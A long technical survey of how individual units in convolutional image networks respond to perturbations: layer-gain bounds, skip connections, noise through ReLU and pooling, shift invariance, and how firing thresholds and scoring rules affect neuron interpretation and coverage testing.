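Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Unit A in the first layer computes x₁ + x₂, and unit B computes x₁ − x₂. Unit C in the second layer adds the two activations.

| Image (x₁, x₂) | A after ReLU | B after ReLU | C | Change in C if x₁ rises by 0.1 | Change in C if x₂ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

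In the first image, both A and B are on. Raising x₁ raises both by 0.1, and C rises by 0.2. Raising x₂ raises A and lowers B by the same amount, so C does not change, although both of its inputs do.

In the second image, B has a pre-activation of −0.4, so it is off and doesn't pass on the change in x₂. Nothing cancels the change that reaches C through A, so C now responds to x₂. Switching a unit off can therefore make a later unit more sensitive to a pixel, even though ReLU itself never enlarges a change.

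### Multiplying the largest gains

Bounding the combined effect of all paths in a large network is easier than following each one. A layer's largest gain is the most it can multiply the L2 norm of a change in its input. For the weights alone, this is the largest singular value, or spectral norm, of the weight matrix W. The product of the largest gains of successive layers is an upper bound on the gain of the whole stack.

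In the example, both layers have a largest gain of √2, so the bound for the two together is √2 × √2 = 2. The gain reaches this bound for the first image, where a change of 0.1 in x₁ changes C by 0.2. For the second image, the largest possible gain is only √2, about 1.41.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues computed these gains for AlexNet. For each convolutional layer, they took the largest gain across all spatial frequencies. The last column below multiplies their values together.

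| Layer | Largest gain | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,440 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,900 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,500 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 793,000 |

A unit's feature map is part of its layer's output, so the same products limit how much the map can change. For a unit in the fifth convolution, the map can change by at most 15,900 times the length of the change in the image.

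These products leave out AlexNet's normalization and pooling layers. Szegedy and colleagues treat max pooling as never enlarging a change, which is true if the windows don't overlap. AlexNet's windows are three positions wide and start two positions apart, so one activation can be the largest value in four windows. A change in that activation then appears four times in the output, which doubles the change's L2 norm. The 793,000 figure is therefore not strictly an upper limit, though this hardly matters because it is so far above anything observed.

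Szegedy and colleagues caution that large values don't imply that adversarial examples exist. They suggest penalizing the gains during training because small enough values would rule such examples out.

### Why the bound is so loose

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared the product with gains measured on data. For one network, the product was 998 and the largest measured gain was 28. For a second, they were 727 and 19. A more careful calculation lowered the first network's bound to 407, still about fifteen times the largest measured gain. Part of the gap may come from the measurements, since sampling can miss the worst case. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that gains measured on data give a lower bound, and that the true largest gain is between this and the calculated upper bound.

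The product's main weakness is that it assumes the worst direction at every layer. Suppose unit A computes 3x₁, unit B computes x₂, and unit C in the next layer computes 3B. Each layer has a largest gain of 3, so the bound is 9. But C doesn't depend on x₁, the input whose changes the first layer enlarges most. It equals 3x₂, so its real gain is 3. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) states that the product is exact only if the direction in which each layer's output grows most is also the direction that the next layer enlarges most.

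The product also ignores which ReLUs are off. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it "overly conservative" because it would hold for any activation function that never enlarges a change, whereas ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. For a given image, many of the slopes are 0 and stay 0 under a small perturbation. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) used this to compute bounds around individual images for AlexNet and two smaller networks. These bounds were well below the product for small perturbations and rose as the permitted perturbation grew, because a larger perturbation can switch on more units.

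### What skip connections add

A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks with skip connections. Each block computes a correction, adds it to the block's input and usually applies ReLU to the sum. If M is the Jacobian of the correction, the Jacobian of the whole block is

D(I + M)

where I is the identity matrix, which copies a change without altering it. Leaving out the D terms, two blocks in a row give

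(I + M₂)(I + M₁) = I + M₁ + M₂ + M₂M₁

A change can skip both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both.

Suppose each of ten consecutive layers multiplies a change in some direction by 0.5. In a plain network, about a thousandth of the change remains after the tenth layer. If each layer has a skip connection that adds its input to its output, each block multiplies the change by 1.5, and the ten together enlarge it about 58-fold. If the layers multiply the change by −0.5 instead, each block with its skip connection multiplies it by 0.5, and it again shrinks to about a thousandth. Skip connections thus stop a change from fading merely because the layers have small gains, but whether it grows depends on the sign and direction of what the layers add.

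Lagzi (2018), in *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, compared plain and residual networks by adding noise to MNIST images. At noise amplitudes below 0.1, the plain network had less noise relative to signal in its last hidden layer than the residual network did. Above 0.1, the plain network's noise grew quickly. It already misclassified images at 0.1, while the residual network did not until the amplitude exceeded 0.5. Both networks were fully connected and used sigmoids, whose shallow slope makes small changes fade unusually fast in the plain network, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about convolutional networks with ReLU.

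Some evidence suggests that the directions of largest gain line up in residual networks, which would let changes compound. *Residual Alignment* (2024) examined a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100 and found that the top singular vectors of the corrections' Jacobians were aligned from block to block. The alignment disappeared without skip connections. However, the largest singular values fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth, which limits how fast an aligned change can grow.

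### Random and adversarial changes of equal size

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) followed perturbations block by block through trained ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10. Each network has three stages of blocks, and the later stages work on smaller feature maps. For each of ten images, they computed an FGSM perturbation that made ResNet-110 misclassify the image, and scaled random noise to the same magnitude. They recorded the difference between the clean and perturbed activations after every block, corrected for the size of the feature maps.

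In the first two stages, random and adversarial perturbations both mostly grew, but the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones increased sharply near the end.

The blocks' singular values help explain how the same layers can do both. If a change has components α₁, α₂, … along a block's singular directions, and the block's gains in those directions are s₁, s₂, …, its length afterwards is

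√(α₁²s₁² + α₂²s₂² + …)

If a block has a gain of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in the other 99, a random change of length 1 typically comes out with a length of about 0.71, because each direction holds only about a hundredth of its squared length. A change of length 1 entirely in the first direction comes out with a length of 5. Because such directions are rare, testing with random noise provides little information about them.

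Most of the singular values that Rothauge and colleagues measured were close to 1, as expected if the skip connection copies a change and the correction alters only some of its components. When they multiplied the skip connection by a constant, this cluster moved to that constant. In the third stage, the number of values above 1 fell slightly and the number at 0 rose, so a change could grow in fewer directions. Adversarial perturbations still grew most in this stage, because by the last block they had become much more closely aligned with the direction of largest gain, while random perturbations had not. Multiplying a perturbation by the Jacobian also gave a good estimate of how much it would grow in the next block.

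The jump partly results from how they chose the perturbations. FGSM targets the classifier's loss, and they kept perturbations that changed the prediction, so a large change just before the classifier is expected. If an attack targeted a unit in the second stage, the change might grow elsewhere in the network. They note that other attacks might behave differently from FGSM. They also measured whole layers, so their results don't show whether a few units or many account for the jump.

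Later work suggests that sudden growth is common. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared attacks with harmless transformations in 12 combinations of dataset and model. Attacks much more often produced growth beyond what the harmless transformations caused. The largest single jump between layers often made up most of the total growth, which an average growth rate per layer would hide.

### Noise that reroutes the paths

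Random noise rarely finds a direction of large gain, but it can still change which paths are open. Essafouri and colleagues trace Gaussian noise through a convolution, an activation function and a pooling layer. After the convolution, the noise has standard deviation s = σ‖w‖₂, as before. If the clean pre-activation is z, the average activation after ReLU is

zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. For the edge unit with z = −0.02 and s ≈ 0.014, the average is about 0.0004, although the clean activation is 0. Essafouri and colleagues call such responses "phantom activations". At the 7% of positions where the noise switches this unit on, its activation averages about 0.006, and a path that was closed in the clean image is open.

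For a smooth activation function, noise shifts the average output by about half the function's curvature at z, multiplied by s². The average rises where the curve bends upwards and falls where it bends downwards.

Max pooling adds its own upward shift. If four activations in a window are equal and well above zero, and each receives independent noise, their maximum rises on average by about one standard deviation of the noise. In a real feature map, the shift is smaller because neighbouring patches overlap and share some of their noise.

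Noise can also change which position supplies the window's output. Suppose the two largest activations are 0.50 and 0.49, and the noise at each is independent with a standard deviation of 0.014. The second exceeds the first about 30% of the time. When this happens, the output barely changes, but the gradient leads back to a different patch of the image. So a unit's value can stay stable even when its input-unit gradient changes, and a gradient computed on one copy of an image may be a poor guide to which pixels matter in a slightly noisier copy.

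Essafouri and colleagues observed this combination in a weather-forecasting model. In a one-step forecast, noise moved the point of largest gradient by up to about 32 km (roughly 13 grid cells) but changed the forecast by less than 1.5%. However, that model contains attention layers and shrinks its maps with strided convolutions, so the experiment doesn't test their explanation based on max pooling. The derivation also covers only one layer at a time. After the first convolution and ReLU, the noise is no longer Gaussian or independent between positions, so the formulas can't be reused unchanged at the next layer.

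### A shift of one pixel

Although pooling often makes a unit less sensitive to small shifts, it can do the opposite when a feature crosses into another window. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (no connection with the neuron-sensitivity study), gives a short example. A row of activations is

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with windows of two, placed two apart, gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position and wraps around at the end, the same pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. A later unit that averages the pooled values would go from 0.5 to 1, although the image has moved by only one pixel.

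Max pooling with a stride of 2 can change its output when the input shifts by one position, because it keeps only every second result and the shift makes it keep the ones it previously discarded. Taking the largest value in each window doesn't cause this change, since with windows at every position the output would move along with the input. A convolution with a stride of 2 has the same problem. If a thin line produces the activations 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, keeping the first, third and fifth gives 0, 1, 0. After the line shifts by one position, keeping the same three positions gives 0, 0, 0.

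In signal processing, this is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new spacing turns into a false, coarser pattern. The standard remedy is to blur before discarding positions. In the pooling example, a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75 throughout for the shifted one. The two outputs still differ, but by much less, and their averages are now equal.

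Zhang tested every layer of a VGG-13 network on CIFAR-10 by comparing the feature maps of a shifted image with shifted copies of the original maps, using cosine distance, for every possible shift. Images and filters wrapped around at the edges, so no content left the picture. Every layer before the first reduction in resolution matched perfectly. After it, the maps matched only for shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, and each further reduction doubled that interval. After five reductions, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to match, which in a wrapped image 32 pixels wide means no shift at all. In the published results, the mismatch grows with each reduction, and blurring removed the sharp losses of agreement.

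Even so, the classifier gave two randomly shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time. Training on shifted images raised this to 96.6%, a five-wide blur alone raised it to 96.3%, and the two together raised it to 98.4%. Zhang reports that the internal pattern also holds in networks trained on shifted images. Training therefore seems to make later layers less sensitive to shifts that still change the responses of units in earlier layers.

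Units in the same layer can also differ in sensitivity. In *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) studied first-layer filters that resemble small patches of stripes. The response of such a filter rises and falls as the image shifts, but if a pooling window includes a peak, its output is nearly the same before and after the shift. They proved that max pooling approximates a measure of the stripes' strength that doesn't depend on their exact position, but only under certain conditions. A filter's stability therefore depends on the width and angle of its stripes.

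Real camera movements also bring new content into view. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this by cropping ImageNet photographs and moving the crop by one pixel, which removed a column of pixels on one side and added a new one on the other. They checked whether the predicted class changed, and also examined the network's representation, the list of values it computes before classification. They used the representation to find the most similar of 1,300 other images from the same class, and recorded whether the shift changed which image was most similar.

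| Network | Same class, random shift | Same nearest image, random shift | Same nearest image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 97.9% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2, trained on a very large unlabelled collection | 97.6% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| AFC, built to be unaffected by wrap-around shifts | 99.1% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

A one-pixel shift changed ResNet50's nearest image about four times as often as it changed the predicted class. The nearest-image figures don't measure how far the representation moved, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost equally similar images. AFC's design removes the effect of discarding positions for wrap-around shifts, yet for about a tenth of images some one-pixel shift of the crop still changed the nearest image. The likely reasons are new content at the border and the way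 the network treats that border.

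## How researchers choose the level at which a unit counts as active

After ReLU, a unit's activation can be any number from zero upwards. But many claims about units are yes-or-no, such as that a unit detects lamps, that it still responds when an object turns, or that a set of test images has exercised it. To make such a claim, researchers choose a firing threshold and count the unit as active wherever its activation exceeds the threshold.

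Applying a threshold to activations lets researchers compare active positions directly with image labels, most of which are also yes-or-no (a pixel belongs to a lamp or it doesn't). Choosing a threshold suited to each unit also removes differences in scale, since an activation of 2 may be exceptional for one unit and ordinary for another.

The drawback of using a threshold is that the size of a change no longer matters, only whether the activation crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a perturbation that raises an activation from 0.98 to 1.02 makes the unit active. One that lowers an activation from 5 to 1.1 does not affect the count, although the next layer receives a far larger change.

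### The same firing rate for every unit

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) gave each unit its own threshold, chosen so that all units would be active equally often. (The first author later introduced FGSM with other colleagues.) They wanted to know whether units keep responding to a feature when the image shifts or rotates. A unit i with activation h fires on an input x if

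sᵢhᵢ(x) > tᵢ

Here t is the threshold and s is either 1 or −1. They included s because some of their networks used an activation function that runs from −1 to 1, so either a very low or a very high value could indicate a feature. They chose the sign that gave the better score, unless training had kept the unit's average activity low.

They then computed two rates. The global firing rate G is the share of random inputs on which the unit fires. For the local firing rate L, they took the inputs that excite the unit most, transformed them slightly, and counted how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is

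S = L / G

Dividing by G penalizes units that are always on. Such a unit has L = 1, but G is also 1, so it scores only 1, the same as any unit that fires as often on transformed versions as on random images.

Goodfellow and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that G = 0.01. The score is then 100 times L, so a unit that keeps firing on a fifth of the transformed inputs scores 20, and the maximum is 100. Some units repeat the same value so often that no threshold gives exactly 1%. For these, they prescribe the smallest threshold with a rate above 1%, but they must mean the largest, since lowering a threshold never reduces the rate.

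The researchers tested units with gratings, which are regular stripes whose position and angle a computer can vary exactly, and with video of natural scenes at 60 frames per second. In the video, the "transformed" versions of a patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. Scores on videos of sideways movement agreed well with scores on shifted gratings. Scores for rotation agreed less well, which the researchers attribute to a hand-held camera that moved in other ways as it turned.

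#### What they found about depth

Most of the tests used stacked autoencoders, which are not convolutional and learn without labels by compressing an image patch and reconstructing it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained versions with one, two and three layers, then retrained the best version of each depth 100 times from different random weights. Deeper networks scored slightly higher on average, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. They lost a little invariance to shifts and gained more invariance to rotation, both in the plane of the image and in depth. Penalties during training had a larger effect than the number of layers. Among one-layer networks, the best combination raised the average score from 25.9 to 32.4.

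The other network was a convolutional deep belief network, an early unsupervised model that shared filters across positions and used a form of max pooling. Its second layer scored well above its first on every test.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted gratings | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Rotated gratings | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

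Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that stacking layers is not enough to produce much invariance, and that built-in mechanisms such as pooling help. The convolutional result supports this, but they warn against comparing the convolutional network's scores directly with the autoencoders', because the receptive fields differ in size. The same problem affects the comparison between the network's two layers. A first-layer pooling unit covers 11 × 11 pixels and a second-layer one 31 × 31, so a three-pixel movement is a much smaller fraction of the second unit's field.

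The firing rate also sets the maximum score, which is 100 at G = 0.01 but would be 20 at G = 0.05, so scores from studies with different rates are not comparable. A higher rate also means a lower threshold, so units in both layers would fire on more of the transformed inputs. Second-layer units already fire on about 95% of shifted gratings and have little room to improve, so the first layer could catch up. Goodfellow and colleagues report results only for the 1% rate, which don't show how much of the gap between layers depends on that choice.

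### A top quantile and an overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, also set a threshold for each unit, but did so to attach a word such as "lamp" or "striped" to the unit automatically. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people or software had labelled the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes.

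The method begins by running every image through the network and collecting a unit's activations at all positions. The threshold T is the level that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of them:

P(a > T) = 0.005

The next step enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, by interpolating between its values, and marks the pixels where the result is at least T. For each concept, the method then compares the marked pixels with the labelled ones using intersection over union (IoU):

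IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

Bau and colleagues compute the IoU from pixel counts summed over the images, rather than averaging a separate score for each image. If the IoU is above 0.04, they call the unit a detector for that concept. If several concepts qualify, they keep the one with the highest IoU.

Suppose a unit's marked region has 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 8,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 1,000/12,000, or about 0.083, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, even though four fifths of its marked pixels are not on lamps and it misses seven eighths of the lamp pixels.

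The two cut-offs also interact. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels compared, then even perfect placement gives an IoU of at most 0.005 divided by the concept's share of those pixels. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, as sky or a common colour might, therefore cannot reach 0.04. At the other end, a concept that covers less than 0.02% can't reach it either. A later version of the method uses the top 1%, which moves the upper limit to 25%. (The share of active pixels can differ somewhat from the nominal figure, because each comparison uses only images with labels of the relevant kind.)

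Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They do not claim the same about the 0.5% quantile, which matters more for measuring perturbations because it determines which changes in activation are counted.

The quantile rule can also fail for sparse units. If a unit's output after ReLU is zero at 99.7% of positions, the top 0.5% includes zeros, so T is zero. The rule "at least T" then marks every pixel of every image. An implementation has to exclude such units or use a strict inequality, and the formula doesn't show which.

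#### Checks on the labels

The quantile rule allows fair comparisons between units and other directions in the same layer. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units that carry the same information. They applied the same quantile rule to the mixtures and found 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the labels don't result from thresholding alone.

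They also asked people whether each label described the patches that most excited the unit. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of labels written by other people. Zhou, Bau and colleagues kept both cut-offs when they extended the work to more networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), and found that textures were especially hard to label.

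Raters saw only the strongest responses, so this check doesn't test whether 0.5% is the right cutoff. A unit's top 0.5% of responses could be to lamps and the next 2% to windows, and its label would still look correct.

### One threshold for all units in software testing

Software engineers measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program by counting the lines of code that run. This doesn't work for neural networks, because nearly every input runs all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input often reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

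coverage = (neurons with output above t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Their printed formula requires a unit to be active on all test inputs, while the one given here requires only at least one. Their description and later papers make clear that one input is enough. Under the printed formula, adding tests could never raise coverage.

One approach uses the same threshold t for every neuron, such as 0. A neuron with zero output has no influence on later layers, much like a line of code that doesn't run. Under this approach, VGG-16 has 14,888 neurons, made up of 9,192 neurons in the fully connected layers and 5,696 channels in the convolutional and pooling layers. Each "neuron" in these last two kinds of layer is therefore a whole channel, and its feature map has to be reduced to one number before it is compared with t.

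If the threshold t is above zero, coverage depends on the arbitrary scale of each unit. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, and halving the next layer's weights on its output, leaves every prediction the same. But the unit's activation doubles, so it may exceed a threshold of 0.5 that it never reached before. Setting t = 0 removes this dependence on scale, but then any positive output, however tiny, counts as much as a large one.

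#### Whether coverage is worth raising

DeepXplore, software by Pei and colleagues, uses gradient ascent to change an image so that it both makes similar networks disagree and activates neurons that earlier tests had not. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. Its images activated on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial ones. Retraining the networks on DeepXplore's images improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

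These results show that the software works, but not that coverage is the reason, because the search also rewarded disagreement directly. The two coverage figures are slight evidence against the measure, since they imply that random and adversarial inputs cover about the same share of neurons, although only adversarial inputs are designed to cause errors.

Later evidence on coverage is mostly unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states that high coverage doesn't indicate an effective testing method, and cites earlier doubts about whether raising coverage is a meaningful goal. Researchers still use coverage, however. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) defends the analogy with program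 testing and builds on several coverage measures.

Under the "at least one" rule, a unit that is above the threshold for 1% of images has a 99.3% probability of being covered by a set of 500 independent images. Ordinary test sets have thousands of images, so coverage at a low threshold soon gets close to its maximum and can no longer distinguish a good test set from a mediocre one.

### Several ranges instead of one

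A single threshold treats everything below it alike. One response is to divide the activations into ranges. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) sets out the standard versions for software testing, which start from the lowest and highest values that each neuron takes on the training data:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides that interval into k equal sections and counts the share of sections, over all neurons, that the tests reach.
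- **Boundary coverage** counts how often tests push a neuron below its training minimum or above its training maximum.
- **Strong activation coverage** counts only the neurons pushed above their maximum.

If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 4 in training, k = 4 divides that range into four equal sections. Test activations of 0.3, 0.8 and 3.5 fall in the first and last sections, so the unit's coverage is 50%. If noise moves 0.8 to 1.05, coverage rises to 75%, although the activation has hardly changed. More sections make the measure more detailed, but they also add boundaries that small changes can cross.

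Under boundary coverage, a ReLU unit that is off for any training image has a minimum of zero, so no test can cover the region below it. The upper boundary depends on the single training image that activates the unit most, so a larger training set usually raises it.

Activation ranges can also help explain a unit. Network Dissection describes only the strongest responses, whereas the clustered explanations proposed by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco in 2023 group a unit's activations into several ranges and describe each separately. For the unit that responds to lamps in its top 0.5% and windows just below, these descriptions would show both concepts. They would also make some perturbations easier to interpret, since a weakened lamp response might fall into the range associated with windows. However, an analyst still has to choose the range boundaries, and must justify several of them instead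 of a single threshold.

### Scores without a firing threshold

The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve is traced by trying every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the unit is more active for a randomly chosen image that shows the concept than for one that doesn't, counting ties as half. If a unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.4 for two images of dogs, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for three other images, the dog image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

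AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so multiplying all of them by ten doesn't change it. This makes units with different scales easy to compare, but AUC can't detect a perturbation that strengthens every response by the same factor.

AUC can also be close to 1 for a poor explanation. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 100 of 10,000 images, all of them pets, and 10 of the 100 show hamsters. If the hamster images are ranked randomly among the 100, the AUC for "hamster" is about 0.995. It is this high because every hamster image ranks above the 9,900 images with weaker responses, even though 90% of the strong responses are to images without hamsters.

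Researchers can also correlate a unit's activations with the concept labels, which takes into account the size of each response as well as its rank. The correlation stays the same if every activation grows by the same percentage, whereas the difference between the average activation with and without the concept grows too.

### One perturbation under different thresholds

An idealized unit shows how much the choice matters. Let its activations follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the average is m, the share above a threshold T is

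P(a > T) = e^(−T/m)

Now suppose a perturbation raises every activation by 10%. An activation exceeds T after the change if it exceeded T/1.1 before, so an active share of q becomes

q^(1/1.1)

The table applies this to four thresholds, each fixed on the unperturbed images.

| Active share before | Active share after | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.81% | 62% | 0.31 |
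| 1% | 1.52% | 52% | 0.52 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 53.3% | 6.5% | 3.3 |

Every row uses the same unit and perturbation. The active region grows by 62% under Network Dissection's 0.5% rule and by 31% under a 5% rule, so the stricter threshold makes the unit look twice as sensitive. In percentage points, the growth is larger under the 5% rule, because more activations lie just below its threshold. The sensitivity ratio, which uses no threshold, is 0.1 in every row.

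This pattern depends on both the perturbation and the distribution of activations. If the perturbation instead adds a fixed 0.1m to every activation, the active share grows by 10.5% at each of these thresholds. Activations in real units may not follow an exponential distribution. A researcher who expects a certain kind of change can run this calculation on a unit's recorded activations instead of using the formula.

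A researcher can't show that a unit responds more to perturbed images by recomputing the top 0.5% threshold from those images, because the active share will again be 0.5% by definition. Recomputing the threshold can be reasonable when the question is where in the image the unit responds most.

### Tests of the scores themselves

Papers had used so many different scores for explanations that it was hard to tell which to trust. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of them with two tests. Each test takes a concept that fits a unit well and adds errors to the concept's labels. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too specific. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if the explanation were too general. A sound score should fall in both tests, and the researchers required this for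 more than 90% of units.

Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The AUC described above fell for only 53% of units in the missing labels test, the same weakness the hamster example shows. Another version of AUC, which thresholds the unit and treats the concept's label as the prediction, had the opposite weakness and fell for 59% of units in the extra labels test.

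"Recall", the share of a unit's active images that show the concept, never fell in the extra labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers measure this when they show people a unit's strongest images and ask whether a description fits. A unit that responds only to dogs would get a perfect score for "animal", even though that label is too broad. The human check of Network Dissection's labels does not detect this kind of error either, although the IoU used to choose the labels does.

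The firing threshold affects these tests because it determines how rarely a unit is active. In simulations of the extra labels test, every score except recall worked when the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. As activity became rarer, the failing scores got steadily worse at distinguishing a perfect concept from one that was too general. Thresholds such as 0.5% or 1% are well within the range where this problem occurs.

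They also tested the scores on units with known functions, such as those in the final layer, each of which represents one class. They measured how well each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They think scores based on continuous activations generally do better because thresholding discards information and because it is hard to find one cut-off that suits all units.

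This is the most direct evidence on how much is lost by using a firing threshold. The loss looks modest when researchers tune the threshold, as they did here using 5% of the units, and could be larger when they take one from an earlier paper. However, final-layer units are an easy case because training pushes each towards a single class. A single threshold might lose more for a hidden unit that responds to different things at different levels. Cosine similarity is also a flawed measure, because adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score.

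### How the image set changes the answer

A quantile threshold depends on both the unit and the images. If a unit responds to lamps, the top 0.5% of its activations over photographs of rooms will come mostly from lamps. Over photographs of animals, the threshold will be lower, and even weak responses to other things will count as activity.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score from a limited set of images can be from its true value. For several scores, the error is with probability 1 − δ at most

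√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For accuracy, n is the number of images. For IoU, it is the number of images where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the error limit for accuracy is 0.014. If the threshold makes the unit active on 0.5% of the images and the concept is equally rare, n is at most 100 and the limit for IoU is at least 0.14. If the threshold instead makes the unit active on 5% of the images, the limit falls to about 0.06. These limits are guarantees, and typical errors are smaller, but a strict threshold leaves less data for estimating IoU. Network Dissection counts pixels, which are far more numerous than images, but pixels in the same photograph are not independent.

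In Yan and colleagues' simulations of units active on 5% of inputs, accuracy stabilized with the fewest images. It did so because most images neither activate the unit nor show the concept, and all of these count as correct. This is not a reason to prefer accuracy, which failed both tests with altered labels. For a concept present in one image in a thousand, AUC needed many more images than IoU to reach the same error.

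To measure stability, the researchers drew 100 new image sets at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and relabelled every unit on each one. They did this with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect, which gets its concept labels from a model trained on images and text. The table shows how often a unit received its most common label.

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
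| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |
| ViT-B/16, which is not convolutional | 91.3% | 51.2% |

On ConvNeXt, Network Dissection gave a unit its most common label in little more than a quarter of the runs, and about seven labels covered 90% of the runs. On ResNet-50, about two labels covered the same share. A method's stability on one network is therefore a poor guide to its stability on another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, since the concepts and the units differ in other ways too.

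Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of likely labels instead of one, and prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates, that it scores clearly higher than the rest, and that the 100 runs are independent, although they all sample from the same collection of images. If that collection has no images of hamsters, repeated sampling cannot reveal that a unit responds to them.

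Differences in terminology also make results harder to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues call recall what Yan and colleagues call precision, and vice versa, because one paper predicts activity from the concept and the other predicts the concept from activity. Both usages are legitimate, but a "recall of 0.8" reported without a definition can mean either that 80% of the active images show the concept or that the unit is active on 80% of the images that show it.

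### What a reader needs to check a threshold

"Top 0.5%" is not a complete description of a firing threshold. A reader who wants to repeat the measurement also needs to know:

- whether the values come from before or after the activation function;
- whether the percentage refers to positions or to whole images and, if to images, whether the study used the average or the maximum of each feature map;
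- which images set the threshold, how many there were, and whether they were perturbed;
- what happened to units with too many zeros to reach the chosen percentage.

A perturbation study should include the active share before and after the change as well as the relative increase, because increases of 62% and 31% are hard to compare without knowing that the shares rose from 0.5% to 0.81% and from 5% to 6.6%. Once the activations are stored, it takes almost no extra computation to repeat the measurement at a second threshold, such as 5% in addition to 0.5%, or to add the sensitivity ratio or the average change in activation, which need no firing threshold.

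Ideally, a paper would include a short table of each unit's quantiles, such as the activation levels it exceeds at 50%, 5%, 1% and 0.5% of positions, for both the original and the perturbed images. Readers could then see how the perturbation changes the share of positions where the unit is active near a different threshold, without running the network again.

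## What covering, recolouring and transforming an image shows about a unit

Network Dissection labels a unit "lamp" because its strongest responses overlap with lamps. But lamps often stand on tables and light up the wall behind them, so the unit might be responding to the table or the bright wall. A researcher can test this by changing one thing in the image, such as the lamp or its colour, and measuring the unit's response again.

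### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion mapping tests every region of an image in turn. For one unit and one image, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
2. Cover a small square in the top left corner, run the image again and record the new activation.
3. Subtract the new activation from the original one and write the result on a map, at the location of the square.
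4. Move the square a few pixels and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

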